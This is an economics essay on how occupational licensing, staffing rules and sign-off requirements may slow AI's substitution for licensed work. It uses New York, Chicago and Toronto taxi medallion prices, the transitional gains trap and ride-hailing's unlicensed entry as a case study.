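# Occupational licensing, incumbent professions and the pace of AI deployment

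## How licences reserve work for people, and what they cost

An occupational licence is a government permit that a person must have to do certain work for pay legally. About a fifth of workers in the United States need one, including doctors, lawyers, electricians, barbers and truck drivers. Legislatures wrote these rules to decide which people could do a job, but the rules now also affect whether a machine may do it.

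A language model can draft a motion (a written request for a judge to rule on some point in a lawsuit) in a couple of minutes. But it cannot file the motion for a client, because only a licensed lawyer may file for someone else, though people may file for themselves. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, raises this example against Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had asked newspaper readers to imagine everyone having a superintelligent lawyer. Such a lawyer would still need a human lawyer to deal with the court.

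Economists have argued for decades about whether licensing rules protect the public or the licence holders. They have measured a good deal, but nearly all of it concerns people whom the rules keep out. Those findings apply only in part to substitution, meaning AI doing work that a person would otherwise have been paid to do.

### Licences, certificates and registers

In her review *Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, 2026), the economist Janna Johnson distinguishes licensing, certification and registration, which people tend to conflate in everyday speech. Under licensing, a person must show competence before doing the work, usually through some mix of schooling, supervised practice and an examination. Certification also involves a test, but people who haven't passed it may still do the work. For instance, anyone may keep a company's books, but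 only a certified public accountant may attest to the accuracy of its financial statements. Registration requires no test, and workers may start once they have given an agency their name, address and perhaps proof of insurance.

The labels in statutes are unreliable. Some states call private investigators "registered" although they must pass an examination or show experience, which effectively makes the rule a licence. What a rule actually requires matters a great deal for AI. Under certification, customers can still choose an uncertified provider, which could in principle be a program, but a licence removes that choice.

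Every licence also has a scope of practice, the set of tasks it allows its holder to perform, and anyone who does those tasks without the licence commits unauthorized practice. If a legislature or licensing board draws that scope widely, people can be required to train for tasks they don't do. Many states, for example, used to make hair braiders train as cosmetologists, which meant learning to cut and dye hair. An occupational licence attaches to a worker, unlike permits that attach to a business or a vehicle, such as the tradable taxi permits that some cities issue.

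States issue over 90 percent of American licences. The federal government licenses airline pilots and ship captains, while some states leave the licensing of electricians to counties and cities. A company selling an AI service nationwide may therefore face fifty different sets of rules on whether the service is legal. The alternative is preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one.

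### Five legal ways to keep a person in the job

Licences are only part of the law that reserves work for people. Rinehart sorts the rest by what each rule governs: who may act, who must be present, who decides, who controls the machine and who bears responsibility.

Licences are the rules on who may act. Rinehart considers them the strongest form of exclusion because a machine cannot qualify for one. They can also cover work that the people selling it never thought of as belonging to a profession. In North Carolina, a federal district court upheld a restriction on drone operators on the ground that their maps and models amounted to surveying, which the state reserves for licensed surveyors.

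A staffing rule requires a person to be present, whether or not the work needs one. American freight trains must carry two crew members, while some European railways run with one. According to Rinehart, Rhode Island requires grocery stores with self-checkouts to keep one staffed checkout open for every three automatic ones.

Rules on who decides let any person or machine do the analysis, but give legal effect only to a human's conclusion. For example, an AI system may summarize all the evidence on a patient, but a doctor must make the diagnosis. Legislators are still adding sign-off requirements like this. Rinehart counts seven states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in insurance coverage or reimbursement decisions.

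Rules on control require a person at the machine, even if that person does almost nothing on an ordinary day. An airliner, for example, must have a pilot and copilot even though it flies mostly on automatic systems. Rules on responsibility make someone answerable for the result. For example, corporate officers must certify regulatory filings, and a securities firm must supervise its trading algorithms.

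For workers, the number of jobs a rule preserves for a given amount of output matters at least as much as its legal form. Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to write a contract and half an hour to check one that a model has drafted. A sign-off requirement lets that lawyer handle ten times as many contracts. Unless demand for contracts also rises tenfold, the profession keeps its authority over them but works fewer hours on them. By contrast, a rule that every train carries two people ties labour to each train, however good the automatic controls become. Licensing may therefore protect fewer jobs than a crude staffing rule, even if it is the strongest exclusion in law, as Rinehart holds.

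It is less clear who keeps the savings from AI. In the opinion article *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that licences still restrict who can sign off work even as AI does a growing share of it. The limited supply of credentials then keeps the price up while the cost of producing the work collapses. The difference is rent, meaning income above what a worker or owner would earn if entry were open, and Lovén expects it to be politically unstable. This argument holds only if licence holders do not undercut one another, a condition Lovén does not examine. If each lawyer could do ten times the work, lawyers would have a strong reason to compete for clients, and prices could fall a long way even if no unlicensed providers entered the market. Rents should last longest where the profession also limits its own numbers or its members' freedom to compete.

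### Whom the rules protect

Sociologists call the wider pattern professional closure, which covers all the ways an occupation keeps outsiders, including machines, from doing its work. The idea goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who described in *Economy and Society* how groups competing for a livelihood reduce competition by excluding anyone who lacks some mark, such as a diploma. He thought examinations and diplomas spread less from a desire for education than from a wish to limit the number of candidates for good positions.

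Licensing is one way to restrict entry to a profession, but not always the most important, as American medicine shows. According to figures from the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, quoted on Timothy Taylor's blog Conversable Economist, the US population grew by 50 percent between 1980 and 2025 and the population over 64 by 140 percent, while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by only 34 percent. The schools had 2.3 applicants for each place in 2025. The country has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Johnson also thinks that school places probably limit the supply of doctors more than licensing requirements do. When the licensing authorities dropped a costly clinical skills examination in 2021, the American Medical Association supported the change, perhaps because it was unlikely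 to bring in many more doctors.

There are two standard explanations of why governments license occupations. One is that the public cannot judge the work. A patient can seldom tell a good treatment from a bad one beforehand, and sometimes cannot tell afterwards either. If customers cannot tell trained workers from untrained ones, they will pay only what average work is worth, and workers have too little reason to train. A licence makes everyone train and may also keep out the least able.

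The other explanation is that the people already in an occupation want less competition. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licensing tends to give a trade control over who can enter it, and that certification could give customers the same information without forbidding anyone to practise. He applied the argument even to doctors. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) made the argument general, claiming that industries as a rule obtain the regulation they live under and shape it to their benefit. Incumbents, the people and firms already in a market when a substitute arrives, have a special reason to favour licensing. Lawmakers usually exempt them from the new requirements, so they receive the higher pay while later entrants bear the cost of qualifying.

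Both explanations can be true of the same law. Taylor uses the economists' phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that supported legal limits on alcohol, the first for moral reasons and the second because the limits were good for business. Licensing laws attract a similar alliance of people who have seen a customer badly hurt and people who would like fewer competitors.

The best case for licensing starts with harm to people who never chose the provider. A badly fitted pipe can let dirty water flow back into a public supply, and bad wiring can burn down a block of flats. Certification, Friedman's alternative, does little for neighbours who had no say in hiring the electrician. It is also a weak remedy where a mistake can cause death or a wrongful conviction, because the customer learns from it too late. Licensing interior designers, as three states do, or auctioneers, as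 22 do, is much harder to defend on these grounds. A client can, for example, judge a designer's work from a portfolio.

Clients still have trouble judging quality when the unlicensed provider is a machine, and the problem may get worse. Lovén points out that institutions long relied on competent-looking work coming from competent people, and that AI has weakened this link by making plausible work easy to produce. But licensing boards examine the person who signs the work, which protects a client from AI errors only if that person reads closely enough to find them. With software, a regulator can also run a check that licensing boards never had, testing one version of a program on thousands of cases and knowing that every customer is getting the same version. The information argument therefore supports some check on AI advice, but it doesn't show that the check should be a human with a licence.

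### How licensing spread

Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) tested the two explanations against historical data in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*. They collected the text of the state and federal acts passed on more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020, and matched these laws with data on what each occupation does and when it organized.

Before 1900 American licensing applied mainly to medicine, law and some transport jobs, such as ship captains. It covered about 6 percent of employment by 1950 and 23 percent by 2020. New laws account for much of that growth, but the shift of employment towards services would have raised coverage to about 12 percent even if legislatures had passed no new laws after 1950. Legislatures passed the most new laws in the early 1970s, and since 2000 most of the increase in coverage has come from hiring in occupations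 that already needed licences.

Other estimates are similar, although they measure slightly different things. Johnson cites an older estimate of 5 percent for 1950. In the federal Current Population Survey, just over 24 percent of respondents now report having a professional certificate or licence. Governments issued about 90 percent of these, so roughly 22 percent of workers have a government-issued one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, also puts the share at more than one-fifth of the workforce.

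The pattern of adoption partly supports both theories. Carollo and colleagues scored occupations on how serious a mistake would be, how complex the tasks are and how much the worker deals with people in person. A rise of one standard deviation in either of the first two scores is associated with a 7-point higher chance that a state regulates the occupation, compared with 9 points for personal contact. Lawyers, pharmacists and physicians, who score near the top, were among the first to be licensed. Licensing later spread to lower-scoring occupations, including barbers and cosmetologists, whom every state licenses although they rank below average on both risk and complexity.

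The timing of regulation points to self-interest. For nine large occupations, including doctors, lawyers and accountants, the researchers compared states before and after practitioners founded a state association. Within five years of the founding, the chance of regulation had risen by over 20 percentage points. The researchers also used immigration from Europe to test the effect of competition. Because immigrants tended to settle where their compatriots already lived and to follow particular trades, the researchers could predict how many would enter each occupation in each state for reasons unrelated to local licensing politics. Occupations that faced more of this competition were more likely to become regulated. AI is a different kind of competitor, but it gives incumbents much the same incentive to seek regulation, and the insurance laws that Rinehart counts may be an early sign of this.

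Licensing laws nearly always stay in place. Legislatures, courts and expiry clauses together permanently ended fewer than 5 percent of the policies in the data, and legislators directly repealed only a fraction of those. Several repeals came after the occupation had nearly disappeared, as with horseshoers, ore assayers and watchmakers. Louisiana began licensing florists in 1939 and dropped the requirement only in 2024, after several court challenges. Regulation also often tightened, as over half of the certification and registration laws later became licensing laws.

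Earlier factory automation affected few licensed jobs because licensing hardly touched manufacturing. AI is arriving in services, where licences are most common. Health care and social services employ just over a tenth of American workers but about a third of those in licensed jobs. Records covering 150 years show that legislatures rarely repeal licensing laws outright, so change is more likely to come through exceptions, a wider scope of practice for other occupations, court rulings or preemption.

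The United States is not unusual in this. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) compared surveys from 44 countries, some of which had never had such data, and found that the typical country licenses about a quarter of its workforce, with a range from 14 percent in Denmark to 42.5 percent in India. Countries with more licensing tend to have lower output per person and larger informal sectors, but Hartley and Kleiner say they cannot tell which causes which, or whether weak institutions produce both. The surveys rely on workers' own reports of needing a licence, so they do not measure how strictly countries enforce the rules.

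### Effects on pay, employment and quality

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) gives the most complete estimate of what licensing costs. It relies on differences in which occupations states license. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin does not, and Texas licenses opticians but Louisiana does not. Using survey data from 2015 onwards, Kleiner and Soltas compare an occupation in states where many of its workers hold licences with the same occupation in states where few do, after allowing for general differences between states and between occupations. The comparison is sound if nothing else about, for example, dental assistants in Minnesota affects both whether they are licensed and what they earn.

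Moving an occupation in a state from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raises wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, and reduces employment by 29 percent. Together, these figures imply that total pay in the occupation falls by roughly a sixth.

To judge how these effects change welfare, Kleiner and Soltas treat a licence as a delay before a career can start. If the training takes τ years and people discount the future at a rate ρ a year, each entrant loses ρτ in utility. Utility in the model is logarithmic, so two years of training at a discount rate of, say, 5 percent lowers an entrant's utility about as much as losing a tenth of his or her consumption would. Fewer people enter and the wage rises. Customers may be willing to pay more because training improves the work. Under the model's assumptions, the change in the number of people choosing the occupation shows what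 workers gain or lose, and the change in total spending on it shows what customers gain or lose.

On balance, licensing destroys about 12 percent of the value that an occupation creates for workers and customers together. Workers bear 70 percent of that loss because their higher wages repay only about 60 percent of what the required training costs them. Customers bear the rest because their greater willingness to pay offsets only about 80 percent of the rise in price. Incumbents whom lawmakers exempt from the training get the higher wages without that cost.

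Most other studies also find that licensing raises wages, but their estimates of the effect differ. Hartley and Kleiner find that licensed workers earn 6 to 19 percent more than comparable unlicensed ones. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries*, which follows American rules from 2017 to 2022, links a 10 percent rise in the number of regulatory restrictions to 3.3 percent higher hourly wages and 4.4 percent lower employment, mostly in low-wage jobs. In a separate study, Nicholas Carollo compared states that adopted licensing early with those that adopted it later or never, and found that wages were only 4 percent higher after 25 years and that employment rose modestly.

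Johnson explains why that last result need not contradict Kleiner and Soltas. If customers believe the licence improves the work, demand for the work grows, and the higher pay may draw in more people than the entry requirements turn away. Licensing can therefore raise or lower employment, depending on the occupation and the licence.

Licensing also affects people outside the licensed occupation. The Cato Institute's *Occupational Licensing* reports that a 10-percentage-point rise in the licensed share of workers is associated with earnings 1.6 to 2.3 percent lower in other occupations that use similar skills, with larger effects for women and for Black and foreign-born Hispanic workers. This is probably because people who cannot enter the licensed occupation compete for similar unlicensed jobs. If AI eliminates unlicensed office work first, the workers who lose those jobs will face the same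 barrier when they look for licensed work.

There is little evidence that licensing improves quality. Researchers have measured quality using online reviews of home repairs, the driving records of Uber drivers, the accuracy of financial statements and the price of malpractice insurance, and nearly all of these studies found little or no effect. The Institute for Justice, which litigates against licensing, lists a mixed result for schoolteachers and a negative one for mortgage brokers, based on foreclosure rates, in *Appendix C*, its table of studies.

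The main exception is midwifery, where poor work killed people. American states began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, which allowed Anderson and colleagues, whose study Johnson describes, to compare deaths in childbirth before and after. Licensing cut maternal deaths by around 8 percent. The finding is about medicine a century ago, but it comes from one of the few places where researchers could see both a serious harm and a difference in the law, and licensing reduced the harm there, as its defenders say it does.

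### What the estimates leave out

All fifty states license doctors and lawyers, so no one can compare states that do with states that do not. Kleiner and Soltas say their main results are uninformative about these two professions. When they extend the trend in their data to occupations that every state licenses, they estimate a net benefit instead of a loss, because licensing raises customers' willingness to pay by about 50 percent. This extrapolates beyond anything they observed, so it is weak evidence by itself. But it is a reason not to apply the 12 percent loss, an average for occupations such as security guards and dental assistants, to surgeons. The model also leaves out harm to third parties, which is a large part of the case for licensing electricians.

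The larger difficulty in applying these studies to AI is that they compare people with people. An unlicensed optician would have charged somewhat less for an hour's work, but a program may cost almost nothing to run, so the price gap could be many times 15 percent. The effect on employment may even be in the opposite direction. Licensing cut employment by 29 percent in these data because the people it excluded would have worked in the occupation. If it excludes software instead, it could keep employment higher than it would otherwise be. The estimates also do not measure how long licensing delays a substitute's entry, because they compare places with different rules rather than following a substitute over time.

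Some researchers have tried to fill the gap by adding institutional barriers to the usual measures of AI exposure, which record only how much of a job AI could technically do. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, built such an index for 923 American occupations. They took 2,087 work activities from a federal database and had four language models give each one a technical score from 0 to 3, for how readily AI could do it, and a risk score from 1 to 5, for how bad a failure would be. A fixed rule then converts the two scores into a likelihood of full automation within one to three years:

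| Technical score | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each task's score is that of its least automatable activity, and each occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. Only 41 occupations, or 4.4 percent, rate as highly exposed. Data scientists score highest, at 0.71, and just over half of occupations score below 0.30. Gao and Huang conclude that risk and compliance insulate most occupations.

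That friction is an assumption built into the index. The rule in the table caps an activity with a risk score of 4 at 0.3, however capable the AI, and Gao and Huang call the thresholds heuristic. The calculation uses no licensing statutes, court rulings or records of actual deployments. The database lists activities without their occupational setting, so an activity receives the same score whether or not a state reserves it for licence holders. Legal barriers also affect the score that is meant to be technical, since the instructions to the models assign a zero to activities involving "critical moral and legal final decisions". Dishwashers and oral surgeons both score exactly zero, although licensing does not protect dishwashers.

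Gao and Huang also had a panel of 31 experts rate 100 of the activities. On the 34 where the models disagreed most, the experts in law, risk and management put the average risk at 2.86, compared with the models' 2.51. These ratings measure opinion rather than behaviour, and Gao and Huang left them out of the index, reasoning that the conversion rule already penalizes risk. They also varied the rule to represent looser and stricter regimes. The ranking of occupations hardly changed, with correlations above 0.98, but this stability cannot show that the barriers are real, because every version starts from the same scores.

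To measure the friction, researchers would need to compare how long a substitute took to arrive for the same task in places with the same technology but different laws. Few such comparisons exist for AI so far. More exist for older substitutes, such as app-booked taxis and nurse practitioners, the nurses with advanced training whom some states allow to treat patients without a doctor's supervision.

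## Taxi medallions and the price of a protected market

A medallion is a tradable permit to operate one taxi, and cities issue a limited number of them. It protects its owner from competition much as a licence protects a lawyer, but the owner can sell it, and cities record the sale prices. Taxis are therefore one of the few trades where anyone can see what protection was worth before and after a substitute arrived. That substitute was ride-hailing, in which passengers use apps such as Uber and Lyft to book drivers who use their own cars.

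New York's system dates from 1937. The city's Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020) recounts that the aldermen blamed low earnings and crowded streets on too many taxis. They capped the number of licences at 13,595, let existing operators keep theirs for an annual fee and allowed owners to sell them. Some owners let their licences lapse, which left 11,787, and the city issued no more until 1996.

A cap like this creates rent when more people want to run taxis at the going fare than the city allows. Fares then bring in more than the cost of the car, the fuel and the driver's time, and no newcomer can compete the difference away. The permit's owner, who is often not the driver, collects that difference. In Boston, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Taxicab Medallion Systems*, about 6,200 drivers competed to lease 1,825 medallions, so an owner could easily replace a driver who refused to pay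 the fee.

### How the price depends on the rent

Suppose a medallion brings its owner a rent of R at the end of each year, and buyers discount future money at a rate r. Each year there is also a chance h that protection ends and the medallion becomes worthless. A year after paying P, a buyer will have received R and, with probability 1 − h, will still own something worth P. The price today is the discounted value of the two:

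P = [R + (1 − h)P] / (1 + r)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + r and collecting the terms in P gives P(r + h) = R, or

P = R / (r + h)

A yearly chance of losing protection therefore lowers a medallion's price as much as an equal increase in the discount rate. With a rent of $72,000 a year and a discount rate of 8 percent, a medallion is worth $900,000 if buyers expect protection to last forever. If they see a 20 percent chance each year that it will end, the medallion is worth about $257,000. Even a 4 percent chance cuts the price to $600,000.

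A lower medallion price can mean either that the annual rent has fallen or that buyers expect it to end sooner. Buyers would also pay about $257,000 for a perfectly safe rent of $20,600 a year. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires a separate measure of the rent, such as what drivers pay to lease a medallion.

If protection is safe and buyers expect the rent to grow at rate g, the price becomes R / (r − g). At an expected growth rate of 4 percent, the $900,000 medallion is worth $1.8 million, although it earns no more today.

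### The rise and fall of prices

New York medallion prices rose for nearly seventy years, then fell by about four-fifths in four years. The figures below up to 2019 come from the task force. Later figures come from the trade newsletter AutoMarketplace (2025), in *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*, and from city records cited by Nessen and Khalifeh (2026), in *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare*.

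| Date | Price | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1940s | $2,500 | Average sale |
| 1985 | $100,000 | Market price |
| 2004 | $360,000 | Highest auction bid for a single medallion |
| February 2014 | $965,000 | Highest auction bid (average $863,742) |
| January 2018 | $188,796 | Average sale |
| November 2019 | $164,518 | Average sale |
| October 2024 | $90,000 | Market price |
| October 2025 | $115,000 | Market price |
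| October 2026 | About $100,000 | Market price |

These prices are for medallions that a person could own singly. Fleet medallions, which owners had to hold in groups of two or more, sold for over $1.1 million each at the peak.

Other cities had the same boom on a smaller scale. Brian Rosenthal's New York Times investigation, republished by The Pulitzer Prizes (2020), found that medallion prices reached $700,000 in Boston. In Chicago they rose from under $50,000 in 2006 to nearly $400,000 in 2013, then fell to $30,000 or less by 2019.

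### Measuring Uber's effect

Toronto has the most useful data, because the city recorded lease payments as well as sale prices. Garnham and Stacey (2022), in *Fighting for Fares*, compared the year before Uber arrived in March 2012 with the year from April 2017, when it was well established. The average price of a taxi licence fell from C$248,923 to C$76,797, and the average monthly lease from C$1,392 to C$871.

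Garnham and Stacey built a model in which buyers and sellers of licences take time to find each other and then bargain over the price. Uber lowers the price by taking fares, which reduces the rent, and by giving drivers an attractive alternative to the taxi trade, so fewer of them want a licence. Garnham and Stacey fitted the model to prices and leases in the two periods, using Google searches for "Uber" to time the change between them. They then simulated each effect separately and found that lost fares accounted for about 53 percent of the fall in price.

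The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. If only the lease payment had changed, the price would have fallen in proportion, to about $156,000. That fall would be 54 percent of the actual drop. The rest must come from the denominator. Yearly lease income was 6.7 percent of the price before Uber and 13.6 percent afterwards, so buyers were demanding about twice the return for holding a licence.

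It is harder to say what worried them. Garnham and Stacey attribute the remainder mostly to drivers' better alternatives, but they chose the value of those alternatives to make the model reproduce the later price. The remainder could equally include a fear that rents would keep falling.

Garnham and Stacey also estimate that, in mid-2012, an 18-month delay to Uber's ride-hailing service was worth about $4,455 to each of Toronto's 5,000 licence owners. They consider this enough to explain the drivers' protests. Still, it is under 2 percent of what a licence cost at the time and a small fraction of the $172,000 that owners eventually lost, because the owners' wealth depended on the rent continuing for decades.

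*A Tale of Two Cities* (Bagchi, 2018) studied 1,078 medallion sales in New York from 2009 to 2016 and 3,278 in Chicago from 2007 to 2016, leaving out transfers at token prices. It related average monthly prices to Google searches for "Uber", the interest rate on medallion loans and drivers' hourly wages, and in New York also to taxi revenue. Prices were lower when searches and interest rates were higher. Between 2013 and 2016, the growth in searches corresponds to a fall in price of about $275,000 for New York's individually owned medallions and $400,000 for its fleet medallions. In Chicago it corresponds to a fall of about $320,000, slightly more than the average price actually fell.

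These are correlations between variables that moved steadily in one direction over the same few years. Bagchi had no comparison city without Uber and no measure of how freely banks were lending, so his estimate for Uber would include any effect of a credit squeeze that came at the same time. He thinks it may be impossible to isolate any single cause.

He also found that medallion prices fell further in Chicago than in New York, even though taxi revenue fell less in Chicago. One reason may be that New York is dense enough for people to hail cabs on the street, and in most of Manhattan only medallion taxis may pick up street hails, so the exclusive right that came with a medallion remained more valuable there.

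### Uber or the lenders

Nearly all of the hundreds of industry veterans Rosenthal interviewed said reckless lending would have brought medallion prices down even without ride-hailing companies such as Uber. Between 2002 and 2014, the price of a New York medallion rose from $200,000 to over $1 million, while drivers' incomes barely changed. By 2013, many buyers were putting no money down. At the peak, a typical buyer earned about $5,000 a month and paid about $4,500 of it to lenders. Owners could keep this up only as long as prices kept rising and they could borrow more against their medallions.

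Some owners pushed prices up deliberately. Evgeny Freidman, who ran a large New York fleet, said he overpaid at city auctions because a higher price made the medallions he already owned worth more. At a Chicago auction in 2006, a group led by New York investors offered about $80,000 per medallion when the median private price was $51,000. Former employees said the group then used the higher valuations to borrow from banks.

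City officials also helped push up medallion prices. New York earned more than $855 million from medallion sales and transfer taxes between 2002 and 2014. Its taxi commission advertised the 2014 auction with a price chart headed "It's Better than the Stock Market", and for a time the prices on its website were on average 13 percent too high. By 2011 one of the commission's analysts had warned in a memo that medallions were selling for more than they were worth. Courthouse News' *AG Demands $810M for Inflating NYC Taxi Medallions* reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, later demanded $810 million from the city for inflating prices. The mayor's spokeswoman called the investigation frivolous and blamed other people's greed.

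Mohammed Hoque, an immigrant from Bangladesh, made about $30,000 a year driving a cab. In 2014 he bought a medallion for $1 million, which would let him earn about $6,400 a month, or $76,800 a year. The medallion would therefore add about $47,000 a year to his income, a return of 4.7 percent. Medallion loans typically carried interest of 3 to 4 percent. By the formula, the price made sense only if the chance of losing protection was about 1 percent a year and he needed no extra return for putting everything he had into one asset. At 4 percent interest and a 10 percent yearly chance of losing protection, the medallion would have been worth about $334,000 to him.

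The lenders' critics are right that the price was fragile, though their main evidence against blaming Uber is weaker. Rosenthal points out that revenue per cab fell by only about 10 percent after Uber arrived, while medallion prices fell by 90 percent. But medallion prices depend on rent, the revenue left after paying for the car and the driver, and those costs hardly fall when passengers leave. If rent was a quarter of revenue, losing a tenth of revenue would remove 40 percent of the rent.

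A collapse in lending also cannot explain why people took fewer taxis. New York's yellow cabs made about 485,000 trips a day in 2014 and 296,000 in early 2018, by which time the app companies were making 600,000. The fall of more than a third in Toronto's monthly lease payments is even better evidence, because a driver who rents a licence has no interest in its resale value. Easy credit explains much of the rise in New York medallion prices, and why drivers rather than banks or fleets owned so many medallions when prices fell. Competition from ride-hailing better explains why prices have stayed near $100,000 long after the reckless lenders failed.

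### What buyers and lenders foresaw

Uber began operating in New York in May 2011. Medallion prices kept rising for about two more years and did not fall sharply until late 2014. Buyers with perfect foresight would have paid less for medallions as soon as they understood what the app could do.

Some medallion lenders seem to have been more cautious than the price suggested. Medallion Financial, one of the main lenders, had been reducing its medallion loans for years when its president, Andrew Murstein, called medallions "little cash cows" on television in 2012. By then Progressive Credit Union, another specialist lender, was selling other institutions most of the loans it made. Its former head denies that this showed a lack of confidence.

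In Chicago, medallion sales fell sharply before prices did. Bagchi counts 507 sales in 2012, 89 in 2014 and 12 in 2015. The average price in 2014 was still about $325,000, but few people were paying it. The median then fell from $194,000 to $50,000 from one quarter to the next. Chicago had offered 50 medallions at a minimum of $360,000 in September 2013 but found no buyers. Five months later, New York sold medallions to more than 150 bidders, 40 percent of whom had filed for bankruptcy by 2019.

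Professional investors also misjudged the speed of the change. Bagchi cites a well-known commentator who valued Uber at $5.9 billion in June 2014, just after its backers valued it at $17 billion. Two years later, its backers valued it at $66 billion.

Buyers may have watched for repeal of the medallion system and missed the threat of competitors entering outside it. The economist John Kay argued in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (2004) that New York could no longer deregulate its taxis because doing so would destroy owner-drivers' savings, and he called the effects of such schemes irreversible. He was right on the narrow point, as New York has never abolished the medallion. But ride-hailing companies entered under the looser rules for cars booked in advance and took the taxis' customers. An owner who estimated h from the politics of repeal would have put it close to zero and still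 lost most of the investment.

### The transitional gains trap

Kay was drawing on the economist Gordon Tullock. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) asked why so many government schemes to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else. He answered that the benefit goes to those already in the industry when the scheme begins. The price of entry then rises until newcomers earn only a normal return, yet ending the scheme would still cause them large losses.

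Robert Higgs illustrates this with lemons in the Independent Institute's *Gordon Tullock and the Transitional Gains Trap*. In the 1930s the American government let lemon growers restrict supply, which raised profits and made their land more valuable. Later buyers paid the full value of those extra profits in the price of the land. They gained nothing from the restrictions, but they have a strong reason to defend them because they would lose part of what they paid if the restrictions were repealed.

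New York taxi operators received their medallions for a small fee in 1937, and they and their heirs could sell them at the market price. In Chicago, one New Yorker's companies bought medallions for $30 million and sold them for $185 million. The roughly 4,000 drivers who bought medallions in New York between 2002 and 2014 paid upfront, mostly with borrowed money, for decades of extra income from limited competition, but received only a few years of it.

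If open entry is worth more to passengers than it costs medallion owners, the public could in principle buy the owners out and leave both groups better off. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, argues that the trap persists because nobody can credibly promise to pay. Phasing out the protection slowly spares owners less of the loss than one might expect, because the medallion price drops as soon as buyers learn that the rent will end.

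Nobody can sell a law or medical licence, so it has no market price that rises as a taxi medallion's does. But newcomers to these professions also pay in advance, through tuition fees and years of forgone earnings. Kleiner and Soltas found that higher wages do not fully repay that cost in many licensed jobs. If AI lowers pay in a profession, the heaviest losses are likely to fall on those who have just qualified and still owe money for their training, while older members will already have collected most of their rent.

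### Debt, relief and compensation

The structure of the loans made the fall in prices much worse for drivers. The task force found that a typical loan ran for three or four years, but its monthly payments were set as if it would run for 25 or 30. Nearly the whole sum therefore came due at the end, and owners paid it by taking out a new loan. Once medallions were worth less than the debts on them, lenders refused to refinance. In a city survey of about 450 owner-drivers, the median debt was $499,000, when medallions sold for around $200,000.

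More than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy by 2019. Eight drivers were known to have killed themselves within about a year, including three medallion owners with overwhelming loans. Three credit unions that had specialized in medallion loans failed, which cost the federal fund that insures credit union deposits about $765 million.

The city's first relief scheme, in March 2021, offered owners grants of up to $20,000 if their lenders cut the debt by at least a fifth and limited payments to $2,000 a month. Under new terms that the city agreed to in November 2021, the grant rose to $30,000, lenders reduced each debt to at most $170,000, and payments could not exceed $1,234 a month. The city also guaranteed the loans, so owners who default do not risk losing their assets. By the end of 2023 the two schemes had helped 1,970 owners and cancelled $451 million of debt, according to the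 New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report for Calendar Year 2023*.

The lenders probably gave up less than that figure implies, because investment funds had bought many of the loans cheaply. One bank sold a batch in 2019 for about $125,000 per medallion, less than the $170,000 that the deal later let lenders keep. The relief came too late for owners who had already lost their medallions, and even the reduced debt was more than a medallion would sell for in 2025. The relief also did not make driving a good living. Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* that yellow cab drivers now take home $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax.

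Owners elsewhere sought compensation in court. The US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take, and Chicago taxi owners argued that the city had in effect taken theirs by letting ride-hailing companies compete under lighter rules. A trial court allowed the case to proceed, but in October 2016 a federal appeals court ordered its dismissal. The judges reasoned that a medallion gives its owner a right to operate a taxi but no right to be free of competition. They compared it to a patent, which does not stop anyone from inventing a different product that takes the patent holder's customers.

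An economic argument also supports denying compensation. If buyers had been guaranteed full compensation, they could have treated h as zero, which alone raises the price in the earlier example from $257,000 to $900,000. Taxpayers would then have insured the speculation, while sellers kept the gains. The argument is weaker where the government sold the permits and advertised them as safe, as New York did. Under the court's reasoning, lawyers or doctors would have little hope of compensation if a legislature let AI systems into their work, so their protection depends on persuading legislators to keep those systems out.

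## How ride-hailing became legal in the United States

A taxi medallion gave its owner no right to be free of competition, but city rules still seemed to forbid ride-hailing. Most American cities required a taxi or limousine permit to carry passengers for pay, and the new drivers had neither. Uber and its smaller rival Lyft started the service anyway, built up a large number of riders, and then asked state legislatures to override the cities that objected. By 2019, 49 states had made ride-hailing legal.

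### Starting without permission

Uber's original app, launched in May 2010, booked professional limousine drivers at fares well above a taxi's. The serious conflict with taxis began with UberX, a cheaper service whose drivers used their own cars and needed no professional licence. Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019), in *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, interviewed Uber managers, city officials and the taxi industry's trade association about how UberX spread. In each new city, a launch team followed a standard "playbook", hired local managers and spent three or four weeks recruiting drivers. A launch usually took about eight weeks, and sometimes as little as four days. Uber seldom asked the city for permission. By the end of 2015 it had entered 208 American markets, nine-tenths of them in the two years after the summer of 2013.

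When officials objected, the companies said that they were technology firms matching drivers with passengers, so taxi rules did not apply to them. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2024) describes this as using a legal grey area. The companies also gave new riders free trips and paid bonuses to drivers who signed up. More drivers meant shorter waits, which attracted more riders, and regular riders would notice if the service stopped.

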